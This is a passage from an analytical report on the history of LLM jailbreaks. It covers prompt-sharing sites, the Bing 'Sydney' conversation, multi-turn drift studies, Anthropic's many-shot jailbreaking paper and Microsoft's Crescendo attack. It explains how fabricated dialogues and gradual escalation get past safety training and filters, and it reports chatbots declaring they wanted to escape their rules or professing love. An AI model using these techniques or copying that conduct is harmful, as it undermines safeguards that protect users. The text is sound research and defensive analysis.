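JailbreakChat, one of the websites in Shen and colleagues' collection, was devoted entirely to jailbreaks. According to *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), people uploaded prompts, the site added them after a brief check, and logged-in users could vote them up or down. A typical entry ended with a blank, so the next user only had to fill in their question.

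This format suits a prompt that works for many questions. It can't hold a Crescendo conversation, because a visitor could have copied only an opening message or some general advice. A fabricated dialogue would have fitted the format, because it is a fixed script followed by the blank. The lack of escalating conversations on the site is therefore no evidence that people weren't having them. A lack of long fabricated dialogues would be slight evidence that people weren't using them, although ChatGPT's website limited how much text a user could enter.

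Shen and colleagues counted 79 prompts on JailbreakChat, dated from February to May 2023, after which the site stopped updating. Piet and colleagues used 188 Internet Archive copies of the now unmaintained site, from February to December 2023, to reconstruct how votes for each prompt changed. They excluded prompts that took several turns or had no blank for a question, which left 76. The site may therefore have held some multi-turn attacks, though the totals of 79 and 76 suggest there were very few.

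Piet and colleagues, who were building a jailbreak detector, left out longer conversations for practical reasons. Single prompts were simpler to study and made up most available datasets, and sending several messages takes more of an attacker's resources. They also believed that most jailbreaks in real use were reusable. That may be true, but the reasoning has some circularity. People collect prompts that others can copy, and researchers then study those prompts because the collections are full of them.

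The same selection affected how Piet and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' data. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 entries and accepted only about 900 as reusable jailbreaks. They rejected 1,036 from FlowGPT because these were long role-play stories written to get explicit content and useless for other questions. Shen and colleagues had checked their labels by giving 400 prompts to three people, who agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. That agreement is compatible with the rejections because Piet and colleagues used a narrower definition of a jailbreak. The rejected stories may well be more interesting for the history of fabricated dialogues, since role-players were used to writing a character's lines as well as their own.

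Logs of real chats would avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on anyone deciding that a prompt is worth sharing. Piet and colleagues used one such source, a timestamped collection called WildChat, to get examples of ordinary requests. They had a model answer each request, examined about 1,200 that led to toxic answers and found 54 more jailbreaks. Their study excluded attacks over several turns, so this search couldn't establish how often users escalated.

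### Later monitoring

A more recent project tried to watch the communities directly. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, ran programs that searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums for new attacks. After removing near-duplicates they had 198 prompts from January to May 2025:

| Source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% |
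| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord's 42.9% as its share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but the data don't support so strong a reading, because the team took a single snapshot and left tracking prompts between platforms for future work. Their diagram of a jailbreak that starts in a forum and travels through GitHub, Discord and Twitter to Reddit is hypothetical. The figures show where their programs found prompts, which depends partly on where the programs looked and how well each search worked. For example, they monitored Twitter, but it accounts for none of the 198.

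They also left out private channels and languages other than English, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may circulate there. Their result fits the earlier finding that Discord matters, but it can't show that attacks usually begin there.

Gasmi and colleagues make another claim relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, that tricks exploiting the limits of context windows often go viral among users long before anyone formally documents them. They cite other work for this but give no dated example. In their experiment, they sent each prompt to the models in 71 altered forms, each as a single message, and classified the replies. Users who adapted each message to the model's last answer would have been as hard to capture with this method in 2025 as they were on JailbreakChat in 2023.

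A fabricated dialogue is a piece of text that a prompt collection can preserve, and a long one from before April 2024 may still be found. An escalating conversation leaves a usable record only if someone describes it, as P24 did, or publishes the transcript, as some of the first people to try Bing's new chatbot did in February 2023.

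## Long conversations with Bing's chatbot, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot next to the search box. Only selected testers could use it at first. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the chatbot was already running partly on GPT-4 in February, a month before OpenAI released that model to the public.

Testers soon published exchanges in which the chatbot lost its helpful manner. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists some of these reports by date. The first, on 10 February, described how a user had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions. The title of Willison's own report, on 15 February, quoted the chatbot as saying it would not harm users unless they harmed it first. An interview in The Ringer (2023) described another exchange, in which a user who wanted to see *Avatar 2* ended up arguing with the chatbot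 over whether the year was 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that some users had received hostile replies from the chatbot, under its code name Sydney, months before the launch.

### Kevin Roose's two hours

The fullest record comes from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who talked to the chatbot for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. Two days later he published the whole transcript along with a column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). Roose was a journalist doing his job, not a hobbyist, but he told The Ringer that he got interested after seeing screenshots from other people who were testing what the chatbot would say.

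Roose sent 61 messages. Early on he asked for the chatbot's code name and operating instructions, and it declined to give them. When he asked whether it wished it could change any of its rules, it said it didn't. They then had a friendly conversation about the Northern Lights and what the chatbot said it found stressful.

In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of themselves that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot mostly summarized Jung. It expressed doubt that a chatbot had a shadow self, but speculated that its own might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules. Roose repeated both wishes in his next message and asked it to be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive.

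Roose continued in much the same way, often picking up a phrase from the last reply and asking for more. When he asked which destructive acts might appeal to the shadow self, the chatbot wrote a list, but a stock apology then replaced it. Roose attributed this to a safety filter. The chatbot refused to show him the list again. He then rephrased the question as purely hypothetical, and this time a list in general terms stayed on the screen. He next asked for something more extreme, which triggered the filter again. The chatbot asked to change the subject and called him pushy and manipulative when he persisted. He apologised and moved on to a lighter topic.

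The chatbot declared its love in reply to Roose's forty-fourth message. By then he had appealed to it as a friend, told it that he trusted and liked it, and accepted its offer to tell him a secret, which was that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. Roose's description of the declaration as coming out of nowhere is therefore a little too strong.

Still, he hadn't asked for anything romantic, and he tried five times to change the subject. When he asked about films and programming languages, the chatbot returned to love both times. Only the last attempt worked, when he asked it to switch to search mode and help him buy a rake. It gave him ordinary shopping advice, but two replies later it was writing about love again.

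The replies also became very repetitive. Nearly every one between the declaration and the rake ended with the chatbot asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. This looks like in-context learning from the model's own replies, although one transcript can't prove it.

### Microsoft's explanation and its caps

Microsoft published its own account of the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, at about the same time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) had covered it by the morning of 16 February. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It gave two likely reasons: a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that the tone problem took a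 lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

The post and Roose's column may not be independent evidence, because Roose had taken his conversation to Microsoft before publishing it, and the post mentions that a few sessions had lasted two hours. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but he told Roose that the length and range of the chat might have contributed to the odd replies.

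On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. The company said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Roose's had 122, counting both sides. After five turns, users had to click a broom icon to clear the context and start a new topic. Some of the people interviewed about their attacks that winter already used the same remedy, called "clean slate".

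Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the limits within days:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's posts. Microsoft executives announced or confirmed the later increases on Twitter, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

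A cap on turns limits every long conversation, including those that people have good reasons to continue. Microsoft soon raised its cap. The March limit of ten turns already allowed the eight at which one automated version of Crescendo now stops, and the later limit of twenty exceeded the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. The company cited steady progress on quality when it raised the limit to ten, but it didn't report in its announcements how often long sessions went wrong before or after the changes. The caps therefore show that Microsoft thought long conversations were the problem, but not how well limiting them worked. Anthropic later considered a related measure, a shorter context window, in its many-shot study, while Microsoft responded to Crescendo with filters that look at several turns together.

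### Drift and escalation

Drift is an unplanned change in a model's behaviour over a long conversation. In escalation, the user deliberately steers the model toward a target. The two can look alike in a transcript, so it helps to know what the user intended. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between users who slowly escalate and conversations that go wrong because of their content. They find the second kind particularly worrying because it can expose people to harmful replies they never sought.

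Roose's conversation contains elements of both deliberate testing and drift. In the shadow-self part, he deliberately tested the chatbot's limits, and he acknowledges pushing it out of its comfort zone. He built on its replies and reworded a question after the filter blocked the answer, as someone using Crescendo would, but he doesn't seem to have had a particular answer in mind. The later part is much closer to drift, since the chatbot kept returning to a subject he was trying to leave.

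Roose's conversation is a partial precedent for Crescendo. It was easily long enough, and it is well documented, with a dated record published more than 13 months before Microsoft's paper. But the mechanism only partly matches. When Roose first asked about destructive acts, the model wrote an answer and a separate filter removed it, so he mainly got around the filter rather than the model's own refusal.

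The transcript also can't show whether the gradual approach was necessary. Roose didn't try the shadow-self question in a fresh session. He first raised it in his fifteenth message, the point at which Microsoft said the trouble began, so the conversation became strange just as it became long. Either of Microsoft's explanations could be right. Roose also suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction about an AI that seduces a human, or that his questions about dark fantasies might have made unhinged replies more likely. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the exchange to improvised theatre, where performers build on what their partners give them. That comparison fits the transcript well, but it doesn't separate the effect of Roose's messages from the effect of the conversation's length.

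The episode shows that users and a major developer knew by mid-February 2023 that a long conversation could weaken the developer's control over a chatbot. Nobody had published a failure rate or isolated a cause.

### OpenAI's statement and newer measurements

Long conversations remained a problem after Bing introduced its caps. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

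Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new test made of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many failures remained.

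Outside researchers have tried to find out what causes drift, which can occur in chats shorter than two hours. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues had copies of Meta's Llama 2 70B talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds.

Lu and colleagues measured how far three open models drifted from their normal assistant behaviour during conversations. They had each model play hundreds of characters and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. They used the difference between its average activations for those characters and for its normal assistant behaviour to measure how assistant-like a reply was. In conversations of up to 15 turns with other AI models acting as users, the three models stayed close to their normal behaviour when discussing coding or writing, but drifted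 in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on this scale (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction). Practical requests kept the models in their assistant role, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself moved them away from it. Roose's conversation followed a very similar pattern. His questions about a shadow self preceded the strangest replies, and his request for a rake briefly brought back the search assistant. This suggests that his subject mattered more than the number of turns, although the chatbot went back to talking about love after the rake request, which shows that the earlier conversation still had some influence.

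Drift is also somewhat related to jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues gave models a role to play in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Models that had moved further from the assistant role tended to give more harmful answers, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

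In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a control that Bing's testers didn't have to separate the effects of length and content. They took a long real session between a programmer and a coding assistant, stopped it at 12 points and asked unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. They asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower for assistant-like behaviour after the real session than after the filler, so length alone can't explain the difference.

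When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, they found the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on which AI model scored it, and the combined score of two of the judges showed no clear effect. In September 2026 they added newer models and found a large shift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, almost none for GPT-6 and an intermediate one for Claude Fable 5.1. A model that names a favourite programming language has changed its manner but hasn't done anything harmful.

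*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) examined more serious behaviour, using conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. An earlier study of such users, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), found that every participant's chatbot claimed romantic or strong platonic affinity with them, so Roose's experience was not unique to one early product. These participants were not typical users, however, so the finding doesn't show how common such claims are.

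Moore and colleagues gave newer models excerpts from the conversations, including the original chatbot's replies, and asked for the next reply. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer conversations also tend to contain more bad replies for a model to copy, so they accounted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and that of relationship-like behaviour by about six. They found no clear effect of length on flattery or, most importantly for jailbreaks, on replies that helped someone do harm.

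A user who pushes on purpose can get results much sooner. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, had an AI model play 50 patients seeking mental health support from three chatbots, in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients followed a prewritten path of increasing pressure, while others adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply. The chatbots broke boundaries at similar rates under both approaches, most often by promising that everything would definitely be fine. But the first breach came after an average of 9.21 turns on the fixed path and 4.64 when the patient adapted. Both approaches are forms of escalation, despite the paper's title. The fixed path resembles the interviewee who asked for ever more paper clips, and the adaptive one is closer to Crescendo.

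## Anthropic's many-shot study

In an appendix to Anthropic's many-shot paper, Anil and colleagues cite Roose's conversation with Bing as an example of how a chatbot's behaviour can drift over a long input, one of several risks they expected longer context windows to bring. For their experiments they wanted a "fruit-fly" of such risks, something simple enough to produce in bulk and to vary one feature at a time. A fabricated dialogue suited this because they could lengthen it just by adding examples. The researchers shuffled the invented exchanges before adding the question they wanted answered.

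### Tasks and models

The study used three kinds of task: harmful requests, personality tests and opportunities to insult the user. The helpful-only model wrote the harmful requests, about 2,500 in each of four categories that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The researchers read 200 from each category to check that a direct answer would be harmful. The personality tests came from an existing set of yes-or-no questions, which a jailbroken model would answer like a psychopath or a narcissist. For the insults, the researchers used 568 innocent questions, on subjects such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, and counted the attack as successful if the model was rude to the user.

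Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, but they compared these with Claude only on the personality tests. The paper claims to have jailbroken the most widely used models of the time, but for models other than Claude, its evidence is their answers to yes-or-no questions about character. The researchers left out Google's models, which didn't give users the probabilities that one of the study's two measures needed.

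### Two measures of success

The simpler measure was the attack success rate, here the share of questions that got a potentially harmful answer instead of a refusal. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and had it classify the answers. Its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time on a set of 2,000 answers.

Counting harmful answers works well for telling a 20% success rate from a 60% one, but not when success is rare. Suppose a few more examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A researcher who collects 256 answers will most likely see no harmful ones in either case and conclude that the extra examples did nothing.

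The other measure uses a harmful answer written in advance, so the model doesn't have to produce one. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer and multiplied these to get the probability of the whole answer. The score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a more effective attack. In the example above, the score falls from 11.5 to 6.9, which makes the hundredfold change easy to see. The measure also takes little compute, because a model that reads a prompt with 100 exchanges computes probabilities for all 100 answers in one pass.

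The score measures how likely a model is to give one prepared answer word for word, but a model can comply in countless other words. On the harmful requests, the scores were in the hundreds, which makes the prepared answer practically impossible, yet Claude 2.0 complied with most requests in some categories once the prompt was long enough. A reader can turn the score into something like a success rate only on the yes-or-no questions, because there are hardly any other ways to word those answers.

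### The power law

The average score fell along a regular curve as the researchers added examples:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model gives the harmful answer after reading them, and E is the average over many questions. The logarithm is natural. C sets how high the score starts, so a high C means that the model resists well when there are few examples. α sets how fast the score falls, so a high α means that resistance weakens quickly as examples are added. K is a floor that the score approaches but never goes below. If K is zero, the relation is a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

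This invented example shows how C and α affect the score. If K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5, the score with 16 examples is 8/√16 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. The other columns show the same model after a developer has doubled C or halved α.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
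| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |

The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a few very resistant questions can pull the figure well below a plain average.

Doubling C makes a harmful answer thousands of times less likely when the prompt contains one example. But an attacker can cancel the effect by using four times as many examples, for instance 1,024 instead of 256 to reach a 61% chance of a harmful answer. Halving α makes no difference with one example, but the attacker then needs more than 65,000 to reach 61%. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore choose to double C, even though halving α protects better against long prompts.

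The straight line isn't exact. With few examples, a version of the formula with one more parameter fitted better, as formulas with more parameters tend to do. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the power law with three other formulas on seven open models and found that all four fitted about equally well. The power law therefore summarizes the measurements well, but it is a less reliable basis for predicting what happens with far more examples than anyone has tried.

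### From five examples to 256

Anil and colleagues sum up the results on Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with five examples and works consistently with 256. Their detailed figures are less tidy. On harmful requests, the attack success rates were:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
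| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Even with 205 examples, Claude 2.0 refused most of the violent or hateful requests. The word "consistently" better describes the results on the other tasks, where the success rate came close to 100% on the personality tests with more than 128 examples and passed 90% on insults at 256. But insults are an exception to the claim about short prompts, because the rate had already passed 50% at around eight examples.

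The paper gives no error bars. All the rates in the table are multiples of 1/256, so each probably comes from 256 questions, which would give a margin of about plus or minus six points for a rate near 50%. The rise down each column is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between deception and discrimination at 205 examples could easily be due to chance.

The rates on harmful requests were still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. Yes-or-no exchanges are much shorter, and about 128 of them were enough for all five models, including Llama 2, whose context window held only 4,096 tokens. So an attack with over a hundred examples didn't always need a long context window, although it did for requests with answers several paragraphs long.

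A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests on Claude 2.0. The best of the other methods already measured on that model succeeded on 2%, and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on none. The second test is a useful check on the size of the effect because it used different requests and a different judge (GPT-4), and its success rate was lower than in three of the four categories in the table at the same number of examples. However, Anthropic was still checking its own result on its own model.

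### What made the attack stronger

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family were more vulnerable. They needed fewer examples and had steeper slopes, which worried the researchers because the most capable models could also do the most harm. In an appendix, the researchers describe a different pattern in an older family of models on two harmless tests, one about common misconceptions and one made of school maths problems. A formula with the same slope for every model size fitted those results accurately, and size affected only the floor.

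The attacker also doesn't need examples that match the final request. When that request concerned deception, examples taken only from the discrimination category failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most categories, this kind of mismatch made the attack less successful, but the success rate still rose as the researchers added examples. They suggest that a long and varied enough script might become a "universal" jailbreak that works for any request.

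Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" made little difference to the slope. Each change shifted the intercept and, if anything, made the attack stronger, possibly because the text looked less like the dialogues used in safety training. The researchers also examined the model's internal representations as it read conversations between speakers labelled "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the representation of each fruit came to resemble that of the user or the assistant. A model can evidently infer each speaker's role from the text alone, which supports counting a dialogue typed as plain text as the same kind of attack.

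Combining the method with other jailbreaks gave mixed results. Adding an agreeable opening to each answer raised the success rate at every length. A string of characters found by automatic search helped greatly in prompts with no examples, but much less in long ones.

### Why more examples help

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking was ordinary in-context learning applied to bad behaviour. If so, a model's performance on harmless tasks should improve along the same kind of curve. They gave six sets of questions, on topics such as logic, trivia and common sense, to the version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet had chat and safety training, and the scores again followed power laws.

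The researchers call this only "some evidence" of a shared mechanism, since two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons, though the prediction could have failed. A shared mechanism would also make the attack hard to remove, because training that stops a model from learning to misbehave from examples may also damage its ability to learn tasks such as translation from them.

The researchers also offer a simplified mathematical model of how a power law could arise. Suppose one part of the network averages a signal from every example, and the rest uses that average to answer the question. The average becomes less noisy as the number of examples, n, grows, and the effect of the noise on the expected answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with a slope of 1. This makes a power law unsurprising, but the measured slopes differed between language models, so the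 explanation is incomplete at best. They left testing it for later.

An earlier theory had already predicted that length would favour the attacker. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, first released in April 2023, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Safety training gives the bad part a very small weight, w. Every sentence in the prompt that the bad part would be more likely to write is evidence in its favour, and its weight grows as it would under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. They prove that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad part's level, with a length in sentences of

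(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where β measures how strongly an average sentence favours the bad part.

If w is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives about ten sentences. If further training makes w a thousand times smaller, the number rises to just over thirteen. Under these assumptions, training that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it only forces the attacker to write a few more sentences.

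Wolf and colleagues tried this on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its text as the prompt. The ordinary chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to their theoretical estimate. Anthropic needed dozens of examples or more to get harmful answers from Claude 2.0, partly because disagreeableness is a much milder failing and Wolf and colleagues used a prompt written by a model trained for the purpose.

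They also considered a real conversation, in which the model's early replies are probably well behaved and count as evidence for the good part. The user then has to write more in total to overcome them. Someone who fabricates the dialogue avoids this problem because none of its replies contain objections.

The theory assumes that the good and bad parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the model weighs evidence roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. A prompt that exists in theory could also be too long for any real context window. Anil and colleagues state the Bayesian assumption when they cite the result. Arora and colleagues give it some support, since one of the four formulas they compared came from Bayes' theorem and fitted about as well as the others. But they don't claim to have shown that models are Bayesian, because formulas with no such basis fitted just as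 well. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training, they found that the training had lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour out.

### Defences that moved the intercept

Anil and colleagues used the power law to judge whether a defence stops the attack or only raises the number of examples it needs. They tracked models through the usual training on example dialogues and then through reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but neither reduced the slope.

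The researchers then trained models against the attack. The training prompts contained up to ten examples, in every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and the correct final answer was always harmless. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, they gave the model attacks of up to ten examples and reduced its reward for harmful answers. The intercept rose again and the slope stayed much the same. Devoting as much as half of the reinforcement-learning prompts to these attacks made no clear difference.

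Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's probabilities more extreme in general, which would raise the score of any unlikely answer without making the model safer. The researchers rescaled the probabilities to check for this effect and found that it could explain only a small part of the rise.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, because the attacker could run out of room. They were reluctant to rely on this, since adding another jailbreak to the script could lower the intercept again. Limiting the context window would stop the attack completely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

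The researchers trained the models on prompts with at most ten examples and tested them on prompts with at most 30, so the conclusion that training fails at much greater lengths is extrapolated from a fitted line. They left open the possibility that a different kind of training would do better. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* later reported flattening the slope for a small open model.

### A warning and twenty refusals

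Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better than training. In one defence, the researchers put 20 harmful questions with refusals in front of the attack, following the method that Wei and colleagues had tried on shorter prompts. In the other, they put a warning before the attack that the coming question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. The attack had 205 examples:

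| Defence | Attack success rate (share of questions) |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 20 refusals in front | 54% |
| Warning before and after | 2% |

The attack's examples may simply have outnumbered the refusals. Adding more refusals might have helped, but the researchers thought it impractical for a defence to have to grow with the attack. The reminder had the advantage of coming last, directly before the model's answer, though they didn't test whether its position mattered.

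The paper is inconsistent about which questions this test used. In the main text they come from the deception category alone, but in an appendix they are 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% success rate in this test is much closer to the average over the four categories with 205 examples (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

More importantly, nobody measured whether a warning about trick questions makes a model refuse more harmless ones, which the researchers say future work should check. They also didn't report a test against an attacker who knew about the warning and wrote the examples to counter it. In its summary, Anthropic said it had put some mitigations in place and was still studying how such methods affected the usefulness of its models, including the new Claude 3 family. It didn't say how well the deployed mitigations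 worked.

### What was new, and why Anthropic published it

The researchers credit the short version of the attack to earlier work and describe their own contribution as measuring how the attack scales with length, finding the power laws and using them to track progress towards a fix. Earlier research had already found that a model's predictions improve along a power law as it reads more text, and other groups were studying how models learn harmless tasks from hundreds of examples at about the same time. The paper connected this work to jailbreaks and added a way to tell whether a defence would last.

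Anthropic gave four reasons for publishing. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix quickly. It had already shared the details in confidence with academics and competing companies, and hoped to encourage a culture in which developers are open about such weaknesses. It thought the attack was so simple that it would probably be discovered by others soon, "if it hasn't been already". It also believed that current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to deal with jailbreaks before more dangerous models arrived.

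In the original version of the paper, Anil and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people could easily adopt the method. They judge that the benefits of disclosure outweighed this risk for now, partly because few high-stakes systems relied on language models at the time.

The rediscovery argument is a strong reason to tell other developers about the attack and a reasonable one to tell the public. If hobbyists might already have the attack, keeping it secret mainly leaves defenders uninformed. The argument about catastrophic risk was explicitly limited to the models of April 2024, so applying it to later models requires a new assessment.

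### Whether the result was obvious

One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic* called the finding "kind of obvious". That is fair about the direction of the effect. People had been steering models with sample conversations since 2020. Wei and colleagues had reported that success rates rose with up to five harmful examples on a small open model, and Wolf and colleagues had a theorem implying that longer prompts should work better.

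It is much less fair about the effect of long prompts on a model with strong safety training. A hobbyist who put eight harmful exchanges into a prompt for Claude 2.0 would have got an answer about 1% of the time at best, and could reasonably have concluded that refusal training had stopped the trick from working. Anil and colleagues call standard training sufficient against the short version of the attack. That is slightly too strong, given how quickly Claude 2.0 learned to insult people, but it holds for the requests that developers worry about most.

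The other forum user was recalling models from before chat formats, when a short dialogue was apparently enough. A few exchanges made Claude 2.0 barely more likely to answer harmful requests. Neither experience would have given a hobbyist a reason to try two hundred exchanges.

Someone might have tried anyway. The lost post about filling a custom GPT's context with example conversation suggests that at least one person had thought of using as much text as would fit. The Llama 2 result shows that over a hundred very short exchanges could work in a window of about 4,000 tokens, so a patient hobbyist could have noticed the effect on yes-or-no questions in 2023. But without access to the training, a hobbyist with a working script could not have known whether the next round of safety training would stop it or only make a longer script necessary.

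## Microsoft's Crescendo study

A hobbyist could have carried out much of Microsoft's study, because that part needed only a chat window and some patience. Anthropic's researchers needed a helpful-only model, a long context window and access to their company's training process.

Crescendo seems to have started with one person trying things out. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024) how he became a "virtual member" of the company's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses. He joined after ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI had shared GPT-4 with Microsoft and the company planned to offer it in Bing. The description of the episode, *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks*, credits him with discovering Crescendo and mentions his experience testing models for vulnerabilities. Like hobbyists, he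 typed to a model to see what it would do, though he was an executive with early access to GPT-4.

### Tests by hand

The later requests in a Crescendo conversation often refer to something in the model's last reply without naming it. The paper's title, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, is one such request, in which "that" refers to something in the previous reply.

Russinovich and colleagues drew up 15 tasks that chatbots normally refuse, from instructions for illegal acts to a profanity-filled rant about inflation. They tested these by hand on several chat systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. Every system complied with most of the tasks.

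The results show only whether Crescendo succeeded on each task, not how often. Hobbyists' screenshots have the same limitation, but the researchers used the same tasks on every system and showed where they had failed. In some of the successes, the model wrote the forbidden text and a separate filter then blocked it, much as a filter had removed the Bing chatbot's list of destructive acts. The researchers confirmed these cases by repeating them through Google's API without the filter. The model's training had failed, but an ordinary user of the Gemini website would not have received the text.

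They also used Crescendo to make ChatGPT and Gemini produce images that the systems would normally refuse, so the weakness wasn't confined to text.

### What each question contributed

The researchers attribute Crescendo's success to the weight a model gives to recent text, especially its own, and compare the attack to the foot-in-the-door technique. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) describes the classic 1966 experiment, in which people who had agreed to display a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one later. The comparison describes the conversations well, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a language model.

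Two small experiments on Llama 2 70B tested the explanation more directly. Llama 2 is an open model, so the researchers could see the probability of each next word. In the first experiment, they started with a friendly sentence from one man to another and gradually added angrier ones, measuring how likely the model was to continue with a particular swear word. The probability rose as the context became more aggressive. This confirmed the accepted view that context affects what a model writes, but the researchers supplied the angry sentences and the model had no request to refuse.

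The second experiment used three questions. The first asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for a short history of one swear word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and a compliant answer with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of those two openings to measure success:

| Questions asked | Probability of complying with the last one |
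|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
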